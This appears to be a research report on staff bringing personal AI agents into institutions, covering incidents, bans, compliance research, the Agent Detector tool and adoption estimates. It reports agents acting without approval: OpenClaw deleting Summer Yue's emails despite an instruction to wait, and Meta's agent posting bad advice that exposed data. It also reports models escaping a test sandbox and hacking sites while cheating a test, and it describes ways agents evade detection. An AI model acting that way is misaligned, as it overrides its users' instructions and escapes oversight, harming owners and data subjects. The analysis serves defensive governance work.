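Five days later Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, wrote on X that OpenClaw had deleted emails from her inbox without her approval. Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend. She had first tried OpenClaw for weeks on an unimportant test inbox, where it performed well, according to TechBriefly (2026). When she connected it to her main inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails, although she had told it to suggest what to archive or delete but "don't action until I tell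 you to".

She couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini it was running on "like I was defusing a bomb", according to her post, which is reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026). The agent's replies afterwards included an apology and a promise that it wouldn't happen again, but neither changed what the agent was able to do.

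LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* reports that the failure occurred during compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the agent program replaces the earlier part with a summary. If the summary omits an instruction, the model no longer receives it. Yue was more careful than most owners, but her small test inbox might never have made the conversation long enough to trigger compaction, which would explain why the trial went well.

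Her instruction to wait was only text in the conversation, and nothing in the program enforced it. If she had given the agent permission to read and label messages but not to delete them, the emails would have been safe no matter what the summary left out.

The episode shows that a senior employee was running a personal agent in the same weeks that an executive was threatening people's jobs over one. It doesn't show that anyone broke Meta's rules, since LatestLY describes the emails as personal, the computer was not a laptop, and nobody has reported that work material was involved. Fortune (2026) called the employee the most talked-about person at Meta for a day, and the story came out only because she told it. An employee whose agent had deleted or leaked work email would have had a strong reason to keep quiet.

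### Restrictions on rival coding agents

Google has banned most employees from using competing tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex because of security concerns, though staff can ask for an exception if they have a business case, according to a former employee quoted by Bloomberg in April 2026. Slashdot's *Google's Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up On AI Coding* reproduces the passage. Bloomberg also reported that some engineers prefer Claude Code, and that some teams at Google DeepMind use Claude, including people who work on Google's Gemini model. Business Today (2026) adds that several DeepMind employees feared the company was losing its edge in coding tools.

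The exceptions thus seem to include some of the people with the most sensitive work. This makes some sense because they also have the most to gain from a better tool, and an approved account can come with contractual limits on what Anthropic does with the text. A Google engineer without an exception has the same motive but no approved way to use the tool.

Google has also pushed its own tools. Android Authority reports that the company tracks how much employees use them, holds mandatory training and requires staff to use AI for certain tasks. These measures will raise the usage figures, but an engineer can meet the requirement at work and still use Claude Code at home, much as the Australian operators' staff kept using public chatbots after getting Copilot.

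The Pragmatic Engineer reports that Amazon barred other AI coding tools because it wanted to improve its own, Kiro, but later allowed Claude Code and Codex. Staff may take a commercial rule like this less seriously than a security rule, particularly if they expect it to be temporary.

#### Meta's worry about what comes in

In the cases so far, institutions have mostly feared information leaving, but in June 2026 Meta restricted coding agents because it feared that rivals' output would end up in its training data. The Information obtained internal guidelines that strictly limited how engineers in Meta's applied AI engineering division could use Claude Code and Codex. Meta was building a replacement called MetaCode.

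Distillation, which means training one model on another's output, is a cheap way to transfer skills, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers to use it to build competing systems. According to The Decoder's *Meta restricts use of Claude Code and Codex*, Meta's policy bars engineers from using AI output to create test tasks or analyse code, and still requires human review. One memo warned of "serious escalations with partner companies" and told some teams to pause certain tasks. Meta responded that it has clear rules for the responsible use of AI tools.

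Meta let engineers keep using the rival products for other work because it still needed them, according to The Next Web's *Meta is telling engineers to handle Claude Code and Codex with care* (2026). Unsanctioned use here would mean using an approved tool for a forbidden purpose, as at Samsung. It would be hard to detect, because code that Claude wrote looks much like any other code once an engineer has saved it in the company's files. This may be why Meta paused some of the work rather than relying on engineers to keep permitted and forbidden uses separate.

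Meta was also trying to control its costs. In the same month, it told about 6,000 employees that it was building a system to track their AI use and spending in real time and to set budgets, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Plans to Crack Down on Employee Token Use* (2026). The system would presumably miss personal accounts, and budgets might make those accounts more attractive, since an engineer who used up her budget halfway through a task could finish it on her own account.

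### How little the laboratories have published

The best-known public restrictions on OpenClaw from AI companies apply to their customers and don't address whether an employee may connect an agent to her work Slack. Google cut off people who were using OpenClaw with Antigravity, its coding product. Anthropic added a technical check to stop outside programs from posing as Claude Code. VentureBeat attributes the trend mainly to the companies' wish to keep usage data and subscription revenue.

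*OpenClaw Might Be a Security Nightmare for OpenAI* (Olson, 2026) describes OpenClaw as "now in the hands of OpenAI" by 23 February 2026, which makes OpenAI an unusual case. An OpenAI employee who runs OpenClaw is closer to trying out her own company's product than to using a competitor's. She could still break a rule by connecting it to internal systems, though OpenAI does not seem to have said publicly what it permits.

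OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind may all have detailed internal rules on outside agents. Outsiders know about such rules mostly from leaked memos, anonymous executives and former employees, and most of this information concerns Meta. This is weak evidence that Meta has a worse problem than the others, because Meta may just have more people who talk to reporters.

Outside evaluators can learn more only with the companies' consent. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, obtained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), this access included non-public information about how the companies use the models internally. The project covered the risks from official agents, and nobody has published a comparable study of the agents that staff bring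 in themselves.

### Bad advice from an approved agent

In March 2026 Meta had a serious security incident in which no one used a forbidden tool. The Information broke the story from an incident report and internal messages, and The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) added the company's response. It unfolded as follows:

1. An employee posted a technical question on an internal forum.
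2. An engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse the question. Meta described the agent as similar to OpenClaw but running in a secure development environment.
3. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, although the answer was meant only for the engineer.
4. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong.
5. For about two hours, Meta staff could see company and user data that they had no authority to view. (The Verge says almost two hours, and ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* says more than two.)

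Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. It said that nobody had mishandled user data, that the agent had only answered a question, and that a label showed the answer came from a bot. It also argued that the employee could have prevented the exposure by checking the advice. This is partly fair, since a colleague might have given the same bad advice. But a colleague would have decided to post it, whereas the agent posted its answer without giving the engineer that choice.

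Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, told ITPro that the agent had not needed privileged access, only a person who trusted its output. So restricting the agent's permissions, which would have saved Yue's emails, would not have been enough here. Requiring a second engineer to review any change to who can see user data would have had a better chance of preventing the incident, whether the bad advice came from a person or a program.

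The incident is easy to confuse with Yue's, a month earlier at the same company, because in each case an agent skipped an approval that its user expected to give. But Yue had chosen, installed and connected her own agent, and only she was in a position to notice the problem and stop it. Meta had supplied the agent in the March incident, so it had records of what happened, staff to respond and the authority to change how the agent worked. Even a perfectly enforced ban on OpenClaw would not have prevented that incident. Approving the agent mainly made Meta better able to find out what had gone wrong and fix it.

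Official agents have also gone beyond their instructions in tests. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* that two OpenAI models escaped a secured test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that Claude models had hacked three organisations. In August Meta confirmed that one of its models had exploited a security flaw after an outside testing company gave the model internet access by mistake.

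These models were taking hacking tests, so the incidents can't show how often an office agent would do anything similar. They are more informative about supervision. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, was struck by how long the companies took to notice. A laboratory that can miss what its own agent is doing in a test it set up is unlikely to do better with an agent on an employee's home computer.

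### The listening device at OpenAI

American security policy defines an insider threat as a person who uses authorised access to do harm, "wittingly or unwittingly". Someone whose agent leaks a research plan would be an unwitting insider threat. In October 2026 the FBI accused an OpenAI engineer of being a deliberate one. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that an approved AI model in a government agency can pose the same kind of risk as a human employee, and that programmes for detecting insiders have not yet adapted.

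OpenAI's security team found a recording device on 30 September during a sweep of a conference room where executives discussed confidential research, product plans and dealings with governments. It was plugged into the back of a television and hidden with a small piece of toilet paper. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, who worked on OpenAI's platform for agents, on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him with secretly recording conversations, an offence that carries up to five years in prison. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) reported that neither OpenAI nor the FBI had found evidence of a leak. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

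Alfozan has not been convicted. On 24 November a judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond. His lawyer said in a motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia, where he is a citizen. Prosecutors replied that they were still investigating, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting. By 3 December they were asking a judge to revoke the bond, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026).

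Even if every allegation is true, the case provides almost no evidence about how many laboratory staff use personal agents. The alleged conduct was covert recording, not an attempt to make work easier, and it involved no personal agent. One arrest is also too little to estimate how common deliberate spying is.

The FBI alleges that Alfozan used his spouse's account to ask a chatbot about building and encrypting recorders. OpenAI would have had no ordinary way to monitor that account, and an employee who simply prefers a rival's chatbot can use a relative's account just as easily. The FBI also alleges that he used a "productivity tool", apparently an internal one, to look up meeting rooms, their calendars and where executives met. As with soldiers' digital profiles, the danger comes from combining such facts, which a personal agent with an employee's access could do for anyone who gained control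 of it.

DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) reported in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* that, after the arrest, researchers called for tighter controls on what employees at AI companies can access. Such controls would help against careless staff as well as spies, because an agent that works through an employee's accounts can't open anything the employee can't. But researchers who can't see each other's work are slower to build on it, and people who find the official systems too restrictive have more reason to go around them.

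### The five-date record

OpenClaw and the rival coding agents need separate columns because the companies' rules treat them differently.

| | OpenClaw at Meta | Rival coding agents at Google |
|---|---|---|
| Tool available | 24 November 2025 | 2025, when Claude Code and Codex came out |
| First known use inside | By early February 2026, Yue's trial on a test inbox, though not for work as far as anyone has reported | By April 2026, at Google DeepMind, apparently with permission |
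| First public harm | 23 February 2026, Yue's post about her deleted emails, which were personal | None documented |
| First specific rule | By 18 February 2026, the executive's order about work laptops | By April 2026, the ban for most employees; exact date unknown |
| First known breach after the rule | None documented | None documented |

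## Which rules reduced harm

Nobody has documented a breach of the rules on OpenClaw at Meta, at Chinese state bodies or at the South Korean firms, but the oldest of these rules is only ten months old. Staff have had years to break the rules on USB drives, fitness trackers and private messaging. Those cases suggest that a rule works best when the institution can enforce it on equipment it controls and when following it takes staff little effort.

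The evidence is thin, because institutions seldom measured a practice before they banned it. When they measured anything, they usually counted a tool's users, which is only a rough guide to harm. The ban on USB drives is the only case where harm clearly fell after the rule, and the military was also cleaning infected computers at the time.

| Measure | Case | Evidence of effect | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
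| Written ban | Pentagon order on geolocation, 2018 | Reporters later found over 1,300 people who had logged workouts at military sites | Later incidents |
| Written ban | Pentagon limits on private messaging, 2012 and 2019 | Staff kept using outside apps, including for the Yemen strikes | Later incidents |
| Stricter wartime ban | Central Command's geolocation policy, February 2026 | Runs at a base in Jordan stopped in March and returned in April | Before-and-after data, for one base under missile attack |
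| Ban combined with a technical clean-up | USB drives, 2008 | New infections subsided within months | Before-and-after data, but the clean-up may explain much of it |
| Ban enforced by technology | Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks, 2026 | Use ended after about seven months | Before-and-after data, on use only |
| Ban enforced by technology | Army block on direct access to email, 2024 | Enrolment in the approved app rose, but some soldiers texted screenshots | Before-and-after data on enrolment; later incidents |
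| Procedures that name the right tool | Army-led group in Wiesbaden | Inspectors found better practice when they returned | Before-and-after data, without figures |
| Official alternative | Copilot at Australian operators | Managers thought it lowered the risk, but staff kept using public chatbots | Opinion only |
| Changed default | Windows stopped running programs from USB drives automatically | This closed the route Agent.btz had used | Follows from the design; no counts |
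| Penalties | Fines on US banks from 2021 | Some firms were still breaking the rules in 2024 | Later incidents |
| Training | Pentagon staff, on outside apps | 96% of components that replied reported training, but officials thought use was still widespread | Opinion only |
| Detection | Homeland Security alerts on uploads to ChatGPT | The alerts caught the acting head of an agency | Later incident, which shows detection but not prevention |

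Changing a default protects even people who do nothing, whereas Strava's privacy controls helped only the runners who switched them on.

Official alternatives probably work better if the institution then blocks the unsanctioned tool. Some Australian operators planned to do this. One manager told Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues that "we'll probably block it after we've given them a corporate-sanctioned version". Nobody has published figures from an operator that did so. The approved tool also has to be safe. TeleMessage's archiving app exposed messages that ordinary Signal would have protected.

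Fines seem to have made some banks check their employees' phones, but the firms were fined, and employees who used WhatsApp seldom paid anything themselves. Rewards may be a better way to reach individuals. *Information Security Policy Compliance* describes an experiment in which participants received real money and said whether they would recommend breaking a company's IT policy. When the company could detect abuse with some certainty, small regular rewards for complying worked best of the schemes tested. The experiment was a questionnaire about imaginary situations, so it is weak evidence about traders or soldiers.

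Training and written policies are still the usual advice. The law firm Steptoe responded to OpenClaw by advising companies to train staff and to consider explicit guidance against unapproved AI tools, but offered no evidence that either works. At the Australian operators, training covered how to handle sensitive data but rarely mentioned unapproved tools.

### The compliance budget

*The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) reports interviews with 17 employees at two large companies. Employees weighed the trouble a rule caused them against the benefits they expected for themselves and the company. According to the paper, they complied up to a certain point, after which compliance fell. The compliance budget is the amount of effort a person will put up with for security before she starts to work around it. This is a more ordinary explanation for rule-breaking than the ignorance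 or malice that managers often assume.

Suppose the procurement officer will tolerate ten minutes of security chores a day. Logging in remotely takes four minutes and sending files through an approved portal takes five. Her ministry then introduces a form for each use of an AI tool, which takes another three. The total is now twelve minutes, so she drops something, possibly the file portal. If this is right, how much a new rule reduces compliance with others depends on the rules already in force, and a ministry could improve compliance with an important rule by scrapping a useless one.

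Sasse's slides, *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, trace this research back to the telecoms company BT, which was worried about the rising cost of password resets. Staff there circumvented the security policies because they could not cope with the work the policies created.

A later study, *Learning from “Shadow Security”* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014), analysed 118 interviews at a multinational company. It found that some staff who considered the official method unworkable neither obeyed nor simply disobeyed, but invented their own precautions, which the researchers called shadow security. Summer Yue's weeks of trials on an unimportant inbox were a precaution of this kind, which was sensible but still failed. *Comply or die is dead*, an analysis of 126 employees' reasons for breaking rules, also found that people saw security as conflicting with productive work.

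#### Testing the idea

*Mitigating the Security Intention-Behavior Gap* (Jenkins, Durcikova and Nunamaker, 2021) used three experiments with students to measure how much effort matters. Interviews can show what reasons people give, but not the size of this effect.

In the first, 80 students played new employees who had to write a financial report. Some needed one password for all the company's systems and others needed three. The researchers scored the passwords out of 5 for how well they followed the company's policy. The average was 3.4 for students with one password and 1.7 for those with three.

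In the second, 147 students ordered supplies from a vendor's website. Some had to set up a device that generated login codes as well as choose a password. Their passwords scored 2.8 on average, compared with 3.6 for the others.

The third study tested a rule more like those on chatbot use. The researchers told 156 students never to reveal a client's identity, then sent them to research printers for that client. On each vendor's site, a chatbot posing as a salesperson asked who the printer was for. About half of the students who had to remember the policy kept the identity secret, compared with 90% of those who saw a reminder just before opening the site.

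Extra effort reduced compliance most among students who had said they intended to follow the policy. Those with weak intentions complied less regardless of the effort required. Persuading staff that security matters may therefore achieve little if the rule still takes a lot of effort to follow.

The second experiment also suggests that the effect of training fades quickly. Students had watched a five-minute security video up to 26 days before the task, and their scores fell by about 0.03 points for each day that had passed. Over 26 days, that is a drop of about 0.8 points, the same as the login device caused. The students chose their own dates, so those who waited longest may have been less careful to begin with. Even so, the result supports reminding people at the moment of use. One Australian operator already shows staff a screen warning them not to share sensitive data.

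The participants were students in invented jobs, and no software enforced the password rules. The third experiment arguably measured the effect of a reminder more than the effect of effort. None of the three tested the budget itself, which would require adding one rule and seeing whether people neglected another. The first comes closest, because students who had to invent three passwords put less care into each.

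For *The Cybersecurity Costs of Employee Stress*, Posey and Shoss (2022) asked more than 330 remote employees to report their stress and their compliance with security policies over ten workdays. 67% broke a policy at least once, and on average employees failed to comply in one task out of 20. Of the knowing violations, 85% were meant to get the employee's own or a colleague's work done, and 3% were meant to cause harm.

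People broke more rules on days when they felt more stress, as a limited budget would predict. One source of stress was feeling constantly monitored by their employer, so a detection programme could provoke some of the behaviour it is meant to catch. The data are self-reported and omit breaches that people did not notice. There may be many of these, since 80% of violators in the study reviewed by Klotz and colleagues did not know they were breaking a rule. Telling staff the rules would help those violators, but people who already know them need rules that are easier to follow.

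### A model in which prohibition fails

*Governing Bring Your Own AI* (Bello and Hastings, 2026) models what happens when employees use personal AI accounts for work under five levels of governance. Level 1 is only a written ban. Level 3 adds approved tools, training, and software that finds sensitive data, inspects what leaves the company and filters websites. Level 5 has all seven kinds of technical control in the model, with continuous monitoring.

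The central quantity is a gap, *G*, the share of risks that existing AI governance frameworks leave uncovered in practice. Bello and Hastings assume that a company can enforce only a quarter of a framework's coverage when employees own the accounts, which gives a baseline gap of 0.77. Controls then reduce it:

*G* = 0.77 × (1 − 0.9*T*)

*T* is the share of the seven kinds of control that the company has in place. At Level 1 it has none, so *G* stays at 0.77. At Level 3 it has three, so *G* is about 0.47. At Level 5 it has all seven, and *G* is 0.08.

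Bello and Hastings conclude that prohibition leaves risk near the baseline. Their model could not have produced any other result, because only technical controls lower the gap and Level 1 has none by definition. The model assumes that a written ban deters nobody. If a ban persuaded half of the staff to stop, the true risk would fall but *G* would not change. The result doesn't apply to a company that enforces its ban by blocking chatbot websites, because blocking is a technical control.

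Bello and Hastings say that their model shows a direction and does not measure anything. They chose the main parameters themselves. The trend held when they varied two of them, but the formulas guarantee that it would. They did not assign numbers to training, accountability or official alternatives, because any figure would have been falsely precise, so the model can't show whether a ban with a good official tool works better than a ban without one. Canale and Soulis cite the model to support the claim that prohibition alone does not solve the problem. That claim is probably right, but the Pentagon's record on messaging is much better evidence for it.

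One incident that Bello and Hastings review shows the limits of blocking. In 2026 an employee of a community bank used a personal device and account to upload customers' names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers to an unapproved AI app. The bank then blocked such apps and tightened access to its data. Blocking them on the bank's network would not stop someone using a personal device on another connection. The tighter access is more useful because it limits the data employees can open and upload.

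### Bans that held

Some bans seem to work. Phones are banned from secure rooms, where people discuss or read classified material, and staff leave them outside. Even Pete Hegseth, whose staff ran a cable from his Pentagon office to his phone, left the phone outside. But that is one anecdote, and there seems to be no published count of phones taken into secure rooms, so the main reason to think this ban works is its mechanism.

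The ban on phones in secure rooms is easier to enforce and follow than the order on fitness trackers. A guard or a colleague can check people at the door. A phone is easy to recognise, whereas a sergeant can't see whether a watch has its GPS on. Following the rule takes a few seconds per visit and doesn't require people to judge which information is sensitive. They can also still do their work, because the rooms contain approved equipment.

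Two other bans share some of these features. The Pentagon could withdraw Claude from classified networks because technicians controlled the servers and analysts had a replacement. The one Australian operator that reported no shadow AI had blocked unapproved tools soon after ChatGPT became popular, before staff came to depend on them. Managers at other operators doubted that blocking could work for long. One said staff can photograph their screens. Another feared that a ban would push people onto their own phones, where managers could not see what they were doing or talk to them about it.

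Even a checkpoint can fail to stop devices its guards aren't looking for, as the smartwatches at Île Longue showed. Similarly, a rule that names only OpenClaw doesn't cover staff who link an ordinary chatbot to their mailbox.

### Controls for agents

The most promising controls apply to an employee's work account. A ministry can't stop her from installing an agent on her home laptop, but it does control the server that holds her work mail, and an agent can't read that mail without getting access from the server or from a device that already has it.

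**Narrow and expiring permissions.** The mail server can let an agent read messages and save drafts but block it from sending or deleting anything. This would have saved Yue's emails, and it would block the simplest way for a hostile email to make the officer's agent send out her bids. It also takes staff almost no effort, because they have nothing to remember. Access that expires after a month or so would cut off agents that their owners have forgotten. Daily expiry would use up the compliance budget, and people would approve renewals without reading them. Some Australian operators have gone further and switched off agent features in tools they otherwise allow.

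**Separate identities.** An agent usually works through its owner's account, so when the procurement officer's agent opens four hundred messages at seven in the morning, the server's log shows her opening them. If the agent had its own account, the ministry could see what it did, limit it and shut it off without locking her out. The ministry could also more easily tell an honest employee's agent from a thief. But an agent that nobody has registered will use her login, so this works only if the server also refuses access to unregistered software.

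**Approved add-on lists.** Just under 1% of the skills on ClawHub were malicious in April, and automated scanners disagreed about a large share of the rest, so it is safer to allow only add-ons that someone has reviewed. Choosing them is difficult because the safest list, one of read-only tools, would exclude most of what people now use. Canale and Soulis cite an analysis of 177,436 agent tools in which tools that change something, rather than only reading it, rose from 27% to 65% of use in little more than a year.

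**Isolated machines.** Running an agent on a separate computer protects the files on the owner's main computer, but not the accounts the agent can log in to. Yue's agent ran on a Mac mini and still deleted the emails in her inbox. Isolation protects much more when the computer also has no internet access, as at OpenAI, but then an agent that depends on an outside model will not run.

No institution has published before-and-after data on any of these controls. The argument for them is based on how the attacks work and on the better record of technical enforcement in the older cases.

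### Detecting agents on office computers

An institution also needs to find agents that staff have not declared. Canale and Soulis built a free program for this, called Agent Detector, and published an evaluation of it in November 2026. It runs on Windows laptops that an employer manages and scans them every hour, as follows:

1. It lists the programs that are running and the outside services they are connected to.
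2. It checks whether any of those services is a known AI provider. For this it uses the provider's own range of internet addresses, if there is one, or the DNS cache, Windows's short-lived record of the site names the computer has looked up.
3. It checks whether a program connected to a model is also running commands on the computer, as an agent would.
4. It searches for installed AI tools and their settings files, which remain when the tool is not running.
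5. If it finds an unapproved tool, it shows the user a notice that she must acknowledge.

The program does not read prompts or files. It never blocks anything, because Canale and Soulis think blocking tools before an employer knows who uses them drives people to channels that are harder to see.

The second step is essential because agents behave much like ordinary software. Canale and Soulis wrote scripts that kept a connection open to an AI service and ran commands, then made copies that did exactly the same with a service unrelated to AI. A detector that relies only on behaviour cannot distinguish the original scripts from the copies.

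#### The test

Researchers tested Agent Detector on one workstation with 12 artificial agents, three AI components that were not full agents, and nine harmless tasks such as installing software. They ran every test five times. With an ordinary user's rights, Agent Detector caught ten of the agents in every run and the other two in three of the five runs, with no false alarms. Two simple rules based on behaviour alone caught nine and ten of the agents but also flagged four of the nine harmless tasks. Searching for the names of known products found none of the agents, because they had no product names. With administrator's rights, Agent Detector missed one agent in every run because of the timing of its scans.

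An employer should expect worse results than these. Canale and Soulis had corrected two of the program's rules after earlier versions failed on the same test. The test also scanned agents within seconds of their starting, whereas a real scan could happen as much as an hour later. It included only 12 agents, so the 95% confidence interval for the share of agents the program catches runs from 74% to 100%.

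#### What it misses

Three more agents escaped completely. One reached its model through an intermediary that was not on the program's list, another ran for only five seconds, and the third ran inside a Linux system on the same computer.

The program can also miss agents because of timing. Many AI providers share internet addresses with unrelated sites, so the program can recognise them only while the DNS cache still holds their names. In a separate test with four such providers, agents stayed connected for six minutes, but the program could not identify any of the connections after five minutes. An hourly scan would usually miss such an agent unless the agent left other traces.

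Another agent, which called its model every ten seconds and disconnected in between, showed up in 15 of 40 scans at random moments. If it ran throughout an eight-hour day, eight independent scans would have about a 98% chance of catching it at least once. But some agents run on a timetable, such as one that summarises mail for a few minutes each morning. The scans also follow a timetable, starting two minutes after the user logs in, so they might catch such an agent nearly every day or never.

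Agent Detector doesn't cover personal devices, so it would not find the procurement officer's agent, which is on her own laptop. The program also doesn't cover agents that run entirely on a provider's servers, as many mainstream ones do. Her ministry would be more likely to find either kind in the mail server's list of software with access to her account.

Nobody has yet tested whether the notice persuades people to stop using the tool. It reappears at every hourly scan while the tool is present, which tries the user's patience, and Posey and Shoss's results suggest that some people will resent the monitoring.

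### Amnesty for people who report

An amnesty costs much less than detection, and it can reach agents on personal devices. The institution promises not to punish staff who report an agent by a certain date, then helps them remove it or set it up safely. Most people who knowingly broke the rules in Posey and Shoss's study were trying to get work done, so they would have little reason to hide an agent if they trusted the promise. An employee who was deliberately stealing information would not come forward.

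The evidence for amnesties is indirect. Some Chinese state bodies ordered staff to report OpenClaw, but nobody has published the results. The SEC gave smaller penalties to firms that reported themselves, which suggests that leniency can produce reports, though not many.

Combining amnesty with detection would also let the ministry estimate how many people use personal agents. Suppose 60 people report an agent, and a detector then finds 40 users, of whom 20 had already reported. Half of the users it found had come forward, so the estimate would be about 120 users in all. The true number would probably be higher, because people who avoid reporting are also likely to be harder to detect. None of the institutions in these cases has published such an estimate.

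## How fast staff are likely to connect personal agents

Nobody has counted the personal agents at these institutions, so the best starting point is how quickly earlier tools arrived and what followed. The table shows the delays between dates in the 14 five-date records. Where an institution made more than one rule, the table uses the one that staff later broke. For Pentagon messaging that is the 2019 instruction, and for personal phones it is the 2024 block on direct email access.

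| Case | Available to first known use | First use to public harm | Public harm to rule | Rule to next known breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USB drives, US military | 8 years or less | Under 1 year | Same month | 1 to 2 years, if the ban covered discs |
| Personal phones, US military | 13 years or less | No known harm | No known harm | Under 2 months |
| Fitness trackers, US military | 8 years or less | About 1 year | 6 months | 7 years 8 months |
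| Fitness trackers, French Navy | 6 years | 10 years | Rule came first, date unknown | Unknown |
| Messaging, US Defense Department | 11 years or less | 5 years | Rule came 6 years earlier | 14 months |
| Messaging, UK government | Unknown | Unknown | 1 month | Unclear |
| Messaging, US banks | 6 years or less | 5 years 7 months | Rule came first, date unknown | Unknown |
| Chatbots, Samsung | 3 months | About 1 month | Rule came weeks earlier | Under 1 month |
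| Chatbots, US Defense Department | 10 months or less | No known harm | No known harm | 16 months |
| Chatbots, US Homeland Security | 2½ years or less | 6 months | Rule came 2 years 3 months earlier | 21 months |
| OpenClaw, companies | 2 months | Days | Under 1 week | None known |
| OpenClaw, Chinese state bodies | 3 months | No known harm | No known harm | None known |
| OpenClaw, Meta | 2 months | 3 weeks | Rule came days earlier | None known |
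| Rival coding agents, Google | About 1 year | No known harm | No known harm | None known |
| **Range** | 2 months to 13 years | Days to 10 years | Rule 6 years early to 6 months late | Under 1 month to 7 years 8 months |
| **Median** | 2½ years (13 cases) | Under 1 year (9 cases) | Rule slightly early (10 cases) | About 15 months (7 cases) |

There are only fourteen cases, and they overlap. Five come from the US Defense Department and three concern OpenClaw. One newly discovered document could change a median by years.

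Staff had usually started using a tool before its first known use, so tools got in faster than the first column shows, and harm took longer to follow than the second column shows.

In the first column, the six older cases took between 6 and 13 years, while the seven AI cases took between two months and two and a half years, with a median of three months. Some of this difference is real, since a chatbot needs only a browser. But reporters and security firms now look for AI tools at work, whereas few people were looking for USB drives in 2003. In five of the seven AI cases, the first known use had permission or did not involve work. The three-month median is therefore a better guide to how soon such a tool turns up than to how soon staff break a rule with it.

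Institutions usually wrote a rule without waiting for a scandal. The rule came first in six of the ten cases that had both, and four other cases have a rule but no documented harm.

The blanks in the last column are not yet reassuring, because the rules on OpenClaw and on Google's rival coding agents are eight to ten months old, and only two of the seven known breaches came that soon after a rule.

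### The first person to connect an agent

A single employee can bring a personal agent into an institution. If each of 3,000 staff independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of connecting an agent to their work accounts, the chance that at least one does so is about 95% (1 − 0.999^3000).

The result depends heavily on the rate. Token Security found OpenClaw at 22% of its customers, which implies about 1 user per 4,000 staff if each customer had 1,000 staff. At that rate, the chance that an institution of 3,000 has at least one user falls to 53%. But the Pentagon has about three million staff, so even a rate of one in a million would give it a 95% chance of having at least one.

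The calculation assumes that people decide independently, which they don't. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, followed Microsoft software engineers from January to April 2026, after the company began offering them the coding agent Copilot CLI. Each week the researchers recorded who opened it for the first time and how many of that person's colleagues had used it in the previous fortnight. An engineer's odds of trying it were about three times as high when more than a quarter of the people under the same manager's manager had used it as when none had. If the engineer's own manager used it, the odds were 82% higher. Teams that do similar work might have adopted it together anyway, so the study doesn't prove that colleagues caused the difference.

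If users come in clusters, an institution is less likely to have any for the same average number of users. With groups of five, for example, an average of three users per institution of 3,000 people means an average of 0.6 groups, and the chance of at least one group is about 45% instead of 95%. An institution that finds one agent is also likely to find others nearby. Unapproved agents probably cluster less than Copilot CLI did, because their owners have a reason not to mention them.

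Staff are likely to connect their first agent early, because linking a mainstream chatbot to a mailbox takes minutes and, as Tarre reported, employees often ran OpenClaw on personal devices that their employers did not manage. An agent that its owner tried once and forgot may still have permission to read their mail, so the number of people who have ever connected an agent matters more for security than the number who still use one. The Microsoft study counted engineers as having kept the tool only if they used it on at least 5 of their first 14 days. That test is sensible for a coding tool, but it would miss people whose abandoned agents still have access.

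### A tenth of the staff

One agent is enough to cause a leak, but once a tenth of staff have agents, an institution can't deal with them case by case. Chatbot use reached that level quickly. Bright and colleagues found 22% of British public service professionals using generative AI in a study published in 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, though some of them had permission.

Agents have spread more slowly outside technical jobs. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, analysed the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. Most of them work for OpenAI, which gives them better data than any survey but also an interest in showing growth. Weekly users rose more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026. They then took everyone who had used either ChatGPT or Codex in the 28 days to mid-June and worked out how many had used Codex:

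- under 1% of people with personal accounts;
- 17.3% of people with business accounts;
- almost all OpenAI staff.

Personal accounts are the closest match for an agent that an employee sets up alone. If 1% of them used Codex in June and that share kept growing fivefold every five months, it would pass 10% in January 2027. Growth from a small base normally slows, so reaching 10% would probably take longer. The share also covers only people who already use OpenAI's products, many of them not for work. But it misses some people who never opened Codex and had a personal agent through ChatGPT, which used tools in about a fifth of its exchanges.

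Surveys of workers give much higher figures, but most ask about AI in general. HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* (2026) reported that up to a third of 6,000 employees surveyed by Lenovo used AI without IT oversight. Hale's *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (2026) reported that half of workers use unapproved tools every month. Udinmwen's *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (2026) reported that two-thirds of office workers admitted secretly using banned AI tools.

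These figures are hard to reconcile with a larger survey by the polling company Gallup. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) reports that only half of 23,717 US employees used AI at work even a few times a year in February 2026. The other surveys probably covered people with more computer-based jobs, and AI use has grown since February. Gallup also found that 13% used AI daily. People who want an agent to read their mail every morning will come mostly from this group, so for a tenth of all employees to have one, about three-quarters of the daily users would need to have one.

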